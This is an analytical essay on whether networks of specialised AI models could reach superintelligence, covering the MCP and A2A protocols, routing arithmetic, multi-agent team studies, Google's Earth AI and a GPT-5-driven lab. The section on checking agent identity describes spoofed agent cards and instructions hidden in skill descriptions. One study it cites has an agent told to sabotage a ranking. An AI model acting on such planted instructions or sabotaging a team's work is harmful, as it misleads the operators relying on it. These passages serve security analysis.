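No machine language of this kind has come into general use, and the success of models that work in ordinary text has made inventing one less urgent. Designers would also have to agree on what the vectors stand for, unless different models arrive at similar vectors on their own.

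*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take strings of symbols as input and others take the positions of atoms, but their internal representations were often similar. Models that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as they became more accurate. If two models already represent the same compounds as similar, a simple converter may be enough to connect them. Balestriero and LeCun needed only ten simulations with text descriptions to fit a converter from a physical model to a text model.

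The similarity was less helpful for structures very unlike those in the training data. For these, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. In the coating search, translation would therefore work best for familiar ceramics and worst for the unusual ones, where a discovery is most likely.

### What ordinary messages leave out

Liu's survey recommends internal states over text for closely connected systems that have similar models and need to be fast, when no person has to read the messages. It does not conclude that internal states are better in general. Text is better for links between organisations and for work that people oversee. Engineers can sometimes translate internal states for inspection, and Zou and colleagues built a mode that does this, but the inspector then has to trust the translation.

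Most links in a large network of specialists would be between organisations. A supplier is unlikely to train a converter for each customer's general model, and it may not want to expose its model's internal states. If the models exchange words, structured data or programs instead, the customer can use the supplier's model without any joint training.

Some of the information missing from these messages is easy to restore. Suppose the materials model gives a 70% chance that a ceramic will keep one crystal structure and expand by 10 millionths per degree, and a 30% chance that it will change to another structure and expand by 14 millionths. If the model reports only the average, 11.2, the general model receives a value that neither structure has. Reporting both values with their probabilities would take two or three more numbers, and might prompt the general model to check for a change of structure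 before the 500-hour test.

Force and texture are harder to convey. A robot tightening a bolt might measure force in three directions a thousand times a second, which comes to 48,000 bits a second at 16 bits per measurement. The sentence "The bolt is tight" omits almost all of this, including the slight catch that a mechanic would recognise as a crossed thread. The robot could send the whole recording to the general model, which could write a program to analyse it. But a controller that has tightened a million bolts may respond to patterns that nobody has named, and neither a recording nor a sentence would convey what it has learned about them.

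Training the controller and the general model together, as Figure did with Helix, could transfer more of that knowledge, but nobody could do this separately for every pair among thousands of independent specialists. The network argument therefore has to rely mainly on messages that systems can exchange without having been trained together. Such messages are good enough for choosing a ceramic or telling a robot which jacket to pack. The bolt example also requires the controller to detect the crossed thread itself and have a way to report it.

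## How agents find one another and divide the work

Systems that share no training can still exchange useful messages, but something has to connect them first. The third premise of the network argument is that agents can find one another and divide work with little effort. The forecast that a network will be the first to reach superintelligence depends on this premise, because thousands of useful connections would have to form quickly.

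Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that, until recently, linking one company's agent to another's took custom code for each pair. Two shared standards now replace much of that code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects a model to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other.

### From a model to a tool

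In the coating search, the general model's tool calls could reach the materials model through MCP. A program called a server, running in front of the materials model, supplies the tool descriptions on request, receives each call as a short structured message and returns the result. If a call lacks something, such as the crystal structure, the server requests it, and the software around the general model repeats the call with that information attached.

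The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Each message now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of a server can handle any request, which makes large services easier to run. An extension called Tasks lets the software start a slow job and check on it later. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). The project is also drafting an extension for files, which would let a model send a long furnace recording straight to an analysis program without reading it itself.

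### From one agent to another

Suppose the turbine maker has no free furnace, and an outside laboratory offers tests through its own agent. With A2A, the job would go roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory publishes an "agent card" at a standard address on its website. This is a structured file that gives the agent's name, its skills with example requests, the formats it accepts and the ways a caller can log in.
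2. The turbine maker's orchestrator fetches the card, finds a skill called "high-temperature coating test" and logs in.
3. It sends a message with the ceramic's composition and an instruction to hold a coated disc at 1,400 °C for 500 hours.
4. The laboratory's agent creates a task with its own identifier and marks it "submitted", then "working". If the laboratory needs to know which alloy the disc is made of, the task pauses at "input required". If someone has to approve the cost, it pauses at "authorisation required".
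5. The orchestrator follows the task by asking for its status, by keeping a connection open, or by giving the laboratory an address for updates.
6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The results, perhaps a table of weights and a set of photographs, arrive as files called artifacts.

By default, the orchestrator's first call waits until the task ends or pauses, so a three-week test could make it time out. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, considers this default the most likely reason for calls that time out. The laboratory also has to store the task in a database, or a restart during the test would erase all record of it.

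The orchestrator receives no information about which model or tools the laboratory used. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), an engineer at the cloud data company Eon gives a practical rule for choosing between MCP and A2A. An MCP tool returns data and leaves the caller to interpret it, while an agent behind A2A does the interpreting itself. By this rule, the materials model belongs behind MCP because it returns three numbers, while a laboratory that reports whether a coating is fit for use belongs behind A2A.

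### Support and actual use

Both standards belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation; A2A joined it in August 2026. MCP has spread much further than A2A. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads overstate use, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. A better sign is that agents now make nearly 20% of all interactive queries at Honeycomb, a software monitoring company.

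The first stable version of the A2A specification, 1.0, was released in March 2026. By November the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was close to release. The number of organisations supporting A2A rose from about 50 to more than 150 in the protocol's first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Huawei has adopted A2A so that its phone assistant can communicate with the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

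Despite this support, usage of A2A remains low, according to the developer Marc Dougherty (2026) in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*. He writes that the most advanced work with several agents still happens on a single machine. Eon fits this description fairly well. About twenty of its specialist agents run inside one service and communicate through ordinary function calls. Eon started using A2A only when three had to run elsewhere, one of them because customers might want to add agents that Eon had not written.

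Little of this activity involves physical machines. The foundation lists phones, cloud computing, finance, company IT and supply chains as the main areas of use, and the best-known additions to the two standards deal with payments, logins, long tasks and files. Factories and laboratories have older standards, such as OPC UA for industrial equipment and SiLA 2 for laboratory instruments. An engineer can use an MCP server to connect agents to a furnace that uses one of these older standards, but still has to decide which commands the agents can send and which temperatures to forbid.

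### Checking who is at the other end

The orchestrator uses an agent card to find out where to send work, so a false card is dangerous. Ghumare describes two attacks. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, or hide instructions in the skill descriptions, which then enter the input of the model that reads them. A2A's defence is a digital signature. The laboratory signs its card with a private key, and any later change to the card makes the signature invalid. The turbine maker still has to decide whether the key's owner is a laboratory it trusts.

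MCP has similar limits. Its official registry verifies who published a server, through a GitHub account or ownership of a web domain, but nobody reviews what the server does (Real Python, 2026). Servers can label their tools as harmless, for example, but client software must treat such labels as hints and distrust them by default.

Longer chains of agents make identity harder to check. The login system of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is built for a person to approve access in a browser. Increasingly, the caller is an agent acting for someone who isn't there, or one that needs to pass part of its authority to a helper. MCP's August 2026 roadmap lists a standard way to handle these cases as work still to do.

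Eon found the same gap in A2A, which has no dedicated field for the name of the person asking a question. Eon's agents need that name because its sales and regional teams may define "active customer" differently, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Its engineers put the name in a field meant for grouping messages. This works because Eon controls both agents, whereas a turbine maker would not control an outside laboratory's agent.

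### What the standards leave out

An A2A skill consists of a name, some tags, a description and examples. The standard doesn't define what the words mean, so a model or an engineer still has to judge which agent suits a task. The Linux Foundation's announcement quotes a Cisco engineer who calls A2A a "syntactic layer" and hopes for richer semantics. In *Scaling Out Superintelligence*, his colleague Pandey (2026) compares today's agents to a Mandarin speaker and a German speaker who can exchange text messages but can't work together. Cisco proposes to build the missing layer, which would give agents shared goals and a shared memory, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

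Differing technical definitions are a better example of how agents can misunderstand each other than Mandarin and German, which general models translate between very well. Suppose the laboratory counts a coating as failed when it loses 2% of its mass, while the turbine maker counts it as failed at the first crack. The report "lasted 400 hours" would seem clear to both but mislead one of them. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* suggests that specialists could use explicit maps of a field's concepts as a common interface. That would help here, but the two companies would first have to agree on the map.

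Neither standard supplies proof of competence, which is expensive to establish for physical work. To show with 95% confidence that a service succeeds at least 99% of the time, a customer needs $n$ trials in a row without a failure, where

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so}\quad n \ge 299.$$

Testing a software agent on about 300 tasks may take an afternoon. If each task is a 500-hour furnace test, the same number would take 17 years in one furnace. Customers will therefore have to rely on reputation, certificates or a smaller sample of tests, as they do with human laboratories.

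Another gap is timing, because both standards can run over ordinary web connections, which don't guarantee how soon a message will arrive. An orchestrator that checks a task every ten seconds will learn of a failure five seconds late on average. That delay is fine for a three-week test, but a robot needs to correct its balance much faster, so control loops have to stay inside the specialist. A2A updates can also arrive twice. If the orchestrator's software starts the next step whenever it receives "completed", a duplicate could make a robot add the same powder to a mixture twice. Programmers have to prevent this themselves by making the software record which updates it has already handled.

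The standards also don't specify who is liable when something breaks. Google and PayPal are building a separate protocol for authorising payments, which can help establish that a customer agreed to a purchase, but not whether the laboratory, the materials supplier or the orchestrator's owner is liable for a blade that fails in flight. When many agents contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any of them responsible, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands".

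### An orchestrator, a market or direct borrowing

Developers can organise a network in at least three ways, which differ mainly in who decides where a task goes.

| Form | Who assigns the work | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Central orchestrator | One agent | An up-to-date picture of what every member can do |
| Market | Buyers, who compare offers | Payment, comparable services and a way to judge quality |
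| Direct borrowing | Each agent that needs help | A way to find helpers and to pass on identity and permissions |

Most working examples use an orchestrator. At Eon, a central agent picks a specialist, passes on the question and assembles the reply. This design is simple to build and inspect, but the orchestrator's job gets harder as the network grows. According to the MCP roadmap, models tend to choose tools less well from longer lists, and the model has to read the whole list before the user asks anything. If each description takes 200 tokens, a list of 1,000 specialists takes 200,000, which would cost $2 at GPT-6 Astra's normal price for input. The MCP project is working on servers that start with a short menu and reveal more as the request becomes clearer. An orchestrator could also pass tasks to lower-level orchestrators, each responsible for one field, though a problem that spans two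 fields might then have no orchestrator responsible for it.

A market can work without any agent knowing every member. A furnace owner with spare capacity lowers the price, and buyers respond without knowing why it fell. But prices work badly when buyers can't judge quality. If good and bad laboratories have equally impressive agent cards, buyers will pay only a price that reflects average quality, and the good laboratories may leave because their tests cost more to run. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars as his example.

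Tomašev and colleagues propose markets with strong safeguards, including separation from the open internet and critical infrastructure, and human checks before an agent's output affects a real system. A network that writes financial reports might need such checks only on its final result. A network that does physical work affects real systems all the time, so the same rule could require a person to approve every furnace run.

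With direct borrowing, any agent can ask another for help. If the laboratory's agent lacks a microscope, it might contact a university that has one. As Tomašev and colleagues note, agents need a way to find one another, such as a catalogue that any agent can search. But each handover adds a chance of error. If 95% of handovers preserve everything that matters, and failures are independent, a chain of five handovers succeeds only 77% of the time. Sending a password along the chain also exposes it to every agent it passes through. To avoid this, A2A passes the request for approval back up the chain and sends the credentials by a separate route.

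### The cost of a connection

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the cost of deploying agents will determine how dense, and therefore how intelligent, the network becomes. They expect adoption to resemble that of electricity and information technology, when companies first spent heavily on reorganising and measured productivity fell before it rose. They also think the spread of shared standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents.

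It helps to separate two kinds of cost. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of connecting a specialist, $v$ the cost of checking its work on each task, and $s$ the gain per task from using it. The connection pays for itself after $q$ tasks if

$$q\,(s - v) > F.$$

Suppose a connection between agents gains $2 a task and checking each task costs 50 cents. If the connection requires $20,000 of custom engineering, it takes more than 13,000 tasks to break even. If a standard cuts the engineering cost to $500, it takes 334 tasks.

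This supports the claim about density. A network might find something that nobody else has by combining models in unusual ways, such as a model of engine wear with a model of powder prices. Few people would use any one of these combinations 13,000 times, but they are worth trying when the models are easy to connect.

But standards mostly reduce $F$. If checking costs more than the gain ($v > s$), the connection is not worth making, even if setup is free. In physical sectors, checking can mean another furnace test or an inspector's visit, so the network could stay sparse there long after it has become dense in office work.

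It is also doubtful that denser connections between agents would make the system more intelligent. A new connection helps only if the orchestrator selects it for the right tasks, which tends to get harder as the list of tools grows.

### Whether networks organise themselves

In the networks described so far, people choose most of the connections. To add an agent to Eon's assistant, a customer pastes in the agent's address and login details. The software then reads the agent's card and can choose that agent for the next question without any new code. Eon also had to add a switch for agents that should respond only when a user names them.

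*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft internet standard, distinguishes discovery before a task begins, such as reading a known address, from discovery during the task, when an agent realises it needs help and searches for it. A self-organising network would need much of the second kind. A2A has no standard registry for agents to search, so companies have to build or buy their own. The Linux Foundation lists work on registries among A2A's plans.

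There is little evidence so far that agents in large open populations divide work among themselves. The best-known such population is on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and soon listed about 1.5 million of them. The security company Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people owned those accounts, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to how many independent agents took part, and posting comments is very different from completing a shared task.

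In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that many copies of one model had coordinated without anyone asking them to. But copies share their training and ways of expressing themselves, so they can work together much more easily than separately built specialists could. A weather model can't join a conversation unless someone has built an interface for it. Better evidence for the premise would be agents from different makers finding one another for a physical job that nobody had arranged in advance, and finishing it for less than it would have cost to have an engineer connect them.

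## Whether joined systems can do what no member can

Shared standards let an orchestrator reach a specialist, but the connection adds little unless the two together can do something that neither can do alone. The network argument depends most on the premise that they can. If they can't, a network of ten thousand specialists is only a convenient way to find the best one for a task.

### Sending each task to the right specialist

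Suppose a team's specialists get 95% of tasks right in their own fields and 40% outside them, while a general model gets 80% right everywhere. A router gives each task to one specialist and picks the right one with probability $r$. The team beats the general model only if

$$0.95\,r + 0.40\,(1-r) > 0.80, \qquad \text{so}\quad r > \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73.$$

Each specialist here is much better in its own field than the general model, but the team does worse than the general model alone if the router sends more than about 27% of tasks to the wrong model. Similarly, in the robot experiments, GPT-6 Astra did far worse when it could hand work to a specialised controller than when it worked alone.

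The accuracy the router needs rises as general models improve. If the general model is right 90% of the time, the router has to be right 91% of the time. At 95%, no router is good enough to give the specialists an edge in accuracy, and their only possible advantages are lower cost and greater speed.

A router does better if it can leave doubtful tasks with the general model. If it sends only half the tasks to specialists and picks the right specialist for 90% of those, the combined system gets about 85% of all tasks right.

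In physical sectors, some routing mistakes are easy to notice. A weather model can't take a protein sequence as input, so a call to it returns an error and the router can try another model. Mistakes are harder to notice when two specialists accept the same input. If two materials models were trained on different classes of ceramics, the wrong one will still return a plausible number.

Even a router that always sends a task to the best member for it can only match that member's performance, so a joined system can outperform all its members only on tasks that need several of them.

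### Long chains of steps

A modest advantage at each step is enough to give a team a joint ability on a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps in ten different fields, every step has to succeed, and failures are independent. The general model completes the whole task $0.80^{10} \approx 11\%$ of the time. A team that always picks the right specialist completes it $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time. No specialist could complete the task alone, because nine of the ten steps would be outside its field.

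Routing mistakes add up too. If the router picks the right specialist only 90% of the time, the team's success rate falls from 60% to 33%.

Now add a checker that catches four failures in five and allows one retry. Each step succeeds with probability

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988,$$

and ten steps succeed together about 89% of the time. But the same checker would raise the general model's success rate from 11% to 47%. An experiment that gave the team a checker and the general model none would credit teamwork with a gain that came largely from checking.

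The 89% also depends on a retry being as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If retries work only half the time, because a system tends to repeat its mistakes, the chain succeeds 74% of the time. In physical work, checking a step may take a 500-hour furnace test, and a failed step may destroy the part.

### Several models or several attempts

Genewein and colleagues observe that today's teams of agents get most of their gains over a single agent from using more computing or working in parallel. Copies of one model can do both, so these gains are not a reason to include specialists. A fair test of what different skills contribute would compare the team with its best member, given as many attempts or as much computing as the whole team.

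*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) proposed a method in which several language models answer the same question and another model merges their answers. Using different models consistently gave better results in the experiments.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) later found the opposite in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, when they replaced the answers of six different models with six answers from the best of them. On a test of ordinary requests, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, the best model alone scored 53.1%. Merging the six models' answers raised this to 59.1%, and merging six answers from the best model raised it to 65.7%. The other five models scored between 25.4% and 43.9% on their own, so including them seems to have lowered the quality of the answers more than their variety raised it.

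Those were all general models. The team also experimented with three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in programming and one in mathematics. The table gives average scores on a test split equally among the three subjects.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One answer from the model with the best average | 54.7% |
| Six answers from that model, merged | 59.7% |
| Six answers from the best mixture of models, merged | 60.0% |
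| One answer from the right specialist for each subject | 61.7% |
| Six answers from the right specialist, merged | 63.8% |

The 61.7% is an average of the specialists' separate scores; Li and colleagues reported the other figures. Asking one model six times added 5 points, and mixing different models added only another 0.3. But the models did differ in skill, since one answer from the right specialist beat six merged answers from the best mixture. Merging answers captured little of the gain available from choosing the right model.

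Li and colleagues told the system which subject each question came from, so it never sent a question to the wrong model. A system that had to identify the subject itself would make some mistakes, though probably few when choosing between mathematics and programming. The models also date from 2024, and general models have since become much better at both subjects.

Adding a different model helped when it was about as good as the first. After 30 answers from one model had been merged, adding a second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about 2%. Adding a model that was 5% weaker reduced accuracy by more than 1.5%.

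### Teams that outvote their experts

Models might make better use of one another's skills if they could talk instead of only having their answers merged. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Teams of four models held four rounds of open discussion, with no assigned roles, and then voted.

In one task, taken from research on human teams, teams of models had to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. Only one model in each team had NASA's expert reasoning. The teams' rankings contained 79% more error than the expert's own. Telling the members which model was the expert did not help, as their rankings still contained 82% more error than the expert's.

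The transcripts suggest that this happens because members compromise with the expert instead of deferring. In one, the expert explains that a portable heater is of little use, because the crew will be on the sunlit side in suits that control their temperature. Another member agrees that these are valid points, then proposes a compromise that moves the heater up to eighth place. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert once they know who it is. Because the teams compromised, though, a member told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

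The Moon task used small, cheap models. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Across the five, the best single model averaged 63.8% and the teams averaged 60.8%. When the researchers told each team which member was the expert on each question, the teams' average rose to 68.0%.

The paper reports a loss of up to 41.1%, measured against the score a team would get if it adopted the right answer whenever any member had it, not against the score of its best member. On Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark with the largest loss, that ceiling was 47.5%. The best model scored 29%, and the team scored 28%, or 36% when it knew which member was the expert. So teams roughly matched their best member when they didn't know who the expert was and beat it when they did, though with only 100 questions,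 differences of a few points could be chance.

The help was unrealistic because the researchers identified the expert on each question from how well the models had answered it, which nobody can know for an unsolved problem. But in a network of physical specialists, people often know in advance which model is the expert, and that is nearly as useful. For example, the weather model is the expert on how strong the wind will be tomorrow.

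These results favour a design in which the orchestrator calls a specialist as a tool and uses its answer, rather than discussing the problem with it. Pappu and colleagues recommend explicit roles and workflows.

### One agent or several on the same budget

The most thorough comparison so far is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It compares 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget that averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. In the main experiments, every member of a team was the same model.

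The table gives average success rates in per cent. "Separate agents" exchanged no messages, and a final step only joined their outputs. The figures marked "about" come from percentage changes the researchers report.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
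| Fixing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read a company's filings while another searches the news and a third looks at the company's operations. The orchestrator's team gained 28 points over a single agent, but agents that never communicated gained about 20. Parallel work therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement and coordination for the rest. The agents were identical, so none of the improvement came from differences in skill.

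In crafting, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up part of the budget.

A third arrangement, in which agents debated, scored 34.7% on web research and 66.4% on office tasks, slightly better than a single agent on both. But across all types of team and task, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

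Kim and colleagues find that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task they checked in software and command-line work. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the study has just six benchmarks and the statistical term behind it is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. If the threshold is real, teams of identical models will stop helping with more and more existing tasks as models improve, and their value will lie in tasks that are still hard for one agent.

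Orchestrators and debates also worked as checkers, reducing factual errors by 22.7% on average. The ideal checker in the ten-step example reduces failures by much more, from 5% to 1.2% per step. The chain would succeed about 60% of the time without a checker, 67% with one that reduces failures by 22.7%, and 89% with the ideal one.

A smaller test used 13 teams of different models on web research. With an orchestrator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. With debate, they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their strongest member. In teams with an orchestrator, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to coordinate specialists with a modest general model. However, the models tested were all general models of different strengths, and a strong general model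 has most of the knowledge that a weak one has.

Communication also becomes expensive as teams grow. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of reasoning turns $T$ to the number of agents $n$:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

In large teams, doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3, so each turn has to be much shorter on a fixed budget. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

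These limits apply to the agents working on a task, so they don't rule out a network with thousands of specialists. The coating search might have access to all of them and call only two or three. The limits would be a problem if the hardest tasks, the ones that would distinguish a superintelligence, needed hundreds of specialists to exchange results continually.

### A theoretical argument for specialists

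Experiments with today's teams can't rule out that better-designed teams would do much better. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that they would, but no experiments.

The first part of the argument is that one model has to compromise. Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters that would be best for task $k$, and $\theta$ the parameters of a single model trained on every task. The cost of using one model for everything is then roughly

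$$\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,(\theta - \theta_k)^{\top} H_k\,(\theta - \theta_k)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is how common the task is and $H_k$ measures how quickly performance falls as the parameters move away from their best values. If any two tasks have different best values, the cost is greater than zero.

This argument assumes that each task has one best setting of the network's parameters. A very large network usually has many settings that are equally good for a task, and some of them may also be good for other tasks. Liao and colleagues reply that performance still suffers wherever tasks pull the parameters in conflicting directions. That does happen in training, but learning one subject can also make another easier to learn. For example, a model that has read English text needs less Python to learn programming.

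The second part concerns data. Let $D$ be the number of independent quantities needed to describe all the tasks together, and $d$ the number needed for the most complex single task. If $K$ specialists each learn one task, the data they need in total, relative to a single model, is proportional to

$$\frac{N_{\text{team}}}{N_{\text{single}}} \propto K^{d}\,\epsilon^{(1-\gamma)(D-d)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error they are aiming for and $\gamma$ is the share of a task's structure that the other tasks have in common with it.

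One example has 100 specialists with $D = 20$, $d = 5$ and a target error of 10%, ignoring the unknown constants. By the formula, the team needs 100,000 times less data than the single model if the tasks have nothing in common, but about 300 times more if they share half their structure. Liao and colleagues maintain that specialists keep an exponential advantage unless the tasks overlap completely. This is true when the target error is small enough, which in this example means below about 5%.

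A more basic problem is that Liao and colleagues assume the single system learns as if all the tasks were one undivided problem, without discovering that they are separate. Real models can discover this. A mixture-of-experts model sends different inputs to different parts of itself, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it fits their routing case. So if routing is as efficient as they calculate, one large model can benefit from it too.

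They also conclude that there is a best number of agents, because more agents allow finer specialisation but make routing harder. Their bound on the total error is

$$\frac{K\,C}{N^{1/d}} + \Delta(K)\,\epsilon_{\pi}(K)$$

where $C$ is a constant, $N$ is the amount of training data, $\epsilon_{\pi}$ is how often the router is wrong and $\Delta$ is the cost of a wrong choice. The first term is supposed to fall as agents are added, but as written it rises with $K$. There is a best number above one only if dividing the work more finely also makes each task easier to learn, which would reduce $C$ or $d$. That may well be true, but it needs evidence.

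Specialised models in physical sectors come closer to the ideal conditions than specialised language models do, because data such as weather maps and protein sequences have little structure in common and a router can easily tell them apart. The calculation therefore supports training a weather model separately more than it supports dividing desk work among specialised models. It gives weaker support for joint abilities, because tasks with so little in common rarely need to be solved together.

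### Google's Earth AI

Google's Earth AI joins specialised models of the physical world to a general model, which makes it one of the closest real cases to the network argument. Bell, Aides and colleagues (2025), in *Earth AI*, describe three groups of specialists:

- Imagery models find objects in satellite and aerial pictures. A related model, AlphaEarth Foundations, summarises satellite images, radar and climate data for every 10-metre square of land.
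- A population model summarises how people use each area, from maps, search trends and anonymised data on how busy places are.
- Environment models forecast weather, river floods and cyclones. The cyclone model produces 50 possible scenarios up to 15 days ahead.

An agent built on Gemini coordinates these models, calling them directly or through smaller agents that manage them. One of Bell and colleagues' example questions is which Indian cities have the most vulnerable populations at high risk of flooding by a certain date. A flood model can forecast where the water will go, and population data can show who lives there, but neither can answer the question alone. The agent has to match the two by place, and it can write code to do so.

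A different test gives the clearest measurement of what joining adds. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes scores for each community's risk from natural disasters. Bell and colleagues tried to predict 20 of these scores for small areas across the country, using the summaries from AlphaEarth, those from the population model, or both. They trained on 80% of counties and tested on the rest. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variation between areas that the predictions explain.

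| Score | AlphaEarth | Population model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Social vulnerability | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Coastal flooding | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Earthquake | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Wildfire | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Using both sets of summaries beat the better single set on 17 of the 20 scores, tied on two and did slightly worse on wildfire. A router that always chose the better set would have averaged about 0.57. So a little over half of the improvement could have come from choosing the better set, and the rest needed information from both models at once, which makes it a joint ability in the strict sense, though a small one.

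The test suited the combined approach because the agency's overall score includes expected losses, social vulnerability and a community's ability to recover. A model of the landscape and a model of the population were therefore almost bound to complement each other. Predicting a score that the agency has already calculated is also easier than predicting the damage from next year's storms.

In this test, Bell and colleagues fed the summaries, which are lists of numbers, into gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The trees combined the summaries without using Gemini or language, so the gain came from training a new model on shared internal representations. The agent has a tool for training models of this kind when a user asks for a prediction, so a general model could order the same analysis, but it would still need examples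 of the right answer to train on.

Researchers at the University of Oxford found larger gains when they added the population model to a system for forecasting dengue fever in Brazil. It raised the $R^2$ of a general-purpose forecasting model from 0.46 to 0.66 for predictions 12 months ahead. Adding it to a combination of several forecasting models produced a smaller improvement, from 0.85 to 0.90, perhaps because the other models had already captured some of the same patterns.

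Earth AI can do things that none of its parts can, but people can do them too. A team of analysts with the same satellite data, population data and flood forecasts could answer the question about Indian cities, and could train the same decision trees. Earth AI's advantage is that someone without the analysts' training can ask the question directly. A superintelligence would have to outperform large organisations of experts in almost every field. Earth AI is a long way from that, since its predictions leave 40% of the variation in a disaster score unexplained.

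## How fast a combined system can learn from the physical world

Google's Earth AI uses measurements people have already made. To outperform large human organisations, a network would also have to discover things nobody has measured. The fifth premise of the network argument is that a network would broaden and improve fast enough to do this. Automated laboratories offer the most direct evidence, because some already use a general model to choose experiments and machines to carry them out.

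### Six rounds with GPT-5

In an automated laboratory, a system proposes an experiment, machines make the samples, instruments measure them, and the system revises its hypotheses and proposes another experiment. In the search for a turbine coating, each round takes at least 500 hours because the discs stay in the furnace that long.

The best-documented recent case connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which an extract of broken-up bacteria makes a protein without any living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a process that went roughly as follows:

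1. GPT-5 designed a plate of 384 tiny wells, with 78 different mixtures repeated four times each, plus controls.
2. A checking program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out.
3. Robots filled the wells and left the mixtures to react, usually for 20 hours.
4. An instrument measured the brightness of each well. The test protein glows green, so a brighter well contained more of it.
5. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

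People also made changes along the way, some of them at GPT-5's suggestion.

| Round | Plates | Main changes that people made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Adjusted ingredients so that the robots could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | Few |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | Improved the DNA and the bacterial extract; gave GPT-5 a computer, web access and another team's record-holding recipe |
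| 5 | 62 | Few |
| 6 | 128 | Scored GPT-5's designs against a checklist written by experts |

After six months and 29,527 mixtures, the best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. The extract and the DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the previous recipe. The robots added a fixed amount of each to every well, so GPT-5 chose only the other ingredients. Each well had a sixth less extract and about 40% less DNA than the previous recipe. At the published prices, getting the old yield from these smaller amounts would have cost about $560 a gram, which accounts for roughly half the saving. But GPT-5's mixtures may have helped to keep the yield up with less extract. Results in plates first beat the old record in round four, when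 GPT-5 got the rival recipe and new tools, and the DNA and extract also improved. Giving a simpler search program the same number of plates would be a good test of what GPT-5 added.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures, loaded the ingredients and ran follow-up tests in larger tubes by hand. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, they could detect nine, and only six reached levels visible in a standard laboratory test. But GPT-5 was reliable within its narrow task, and only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors.

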